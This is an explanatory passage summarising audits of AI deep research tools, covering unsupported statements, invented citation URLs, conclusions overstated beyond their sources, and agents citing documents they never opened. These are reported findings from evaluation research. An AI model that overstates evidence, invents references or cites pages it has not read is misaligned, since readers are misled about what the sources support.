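*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited five deep research products in August 2025, using 303 questions. It counted a statement as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer backed it up. The share of unsupported statements was 12.5% for OpenAI's product, 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for You.com, 90.2% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity.

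The higher figures need caution. They cover only statements relevant to the question, about three per answer for Gemini. About 15% of the source pages were unreadable, often because of paywalls, so some statements may have had support that the audit couldn't check. The judge's verdicts also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

Measured citation accuracy depends heavily on the method used. Du and colleagues found that 90% of Perplexity's citations supported their statements, whereas Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found 58%. The two studies used different questions, dates and judges.

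Newer audits check how fully a citation supports its claim and whether the cited web address is real. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers. A single model rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as not supporting it. The model read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even systems with web search invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

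A report can also cite relevant pages and still overstate the evidence in them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the conclusions in seven systems' reports with all the documents each report cited. For every system on every benchmark, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence. On one set of questions, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a conclusion as too strong.

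One report claimed that three techniques together would stop a very large model from slowing down. The sources showed that each technique could save computing time in some settings, but none tested the combination. A divided pipeline could easily produce this kind of error, because three sub-agents could each return an accurate finding and the orchestrator could join them into a conclusion that no source supports. Each citation would still lead to a page that supports part of that conclusion.

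Many agents also cite pages they have barely read. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their wording to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. This suggests a limit to the remedy that Hirsch and colleagues tried, since a search excerpt can point to the right page but omit a qualification that appears later on it.

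Automatic checkers can reduce the work of verifying a long report, but they make mistakes. In *DeepFact* (2026), the best checker judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checking system. At 83.4% accuracy, the best checker would give about 17 wrong verdicts on a report with 100 claims.
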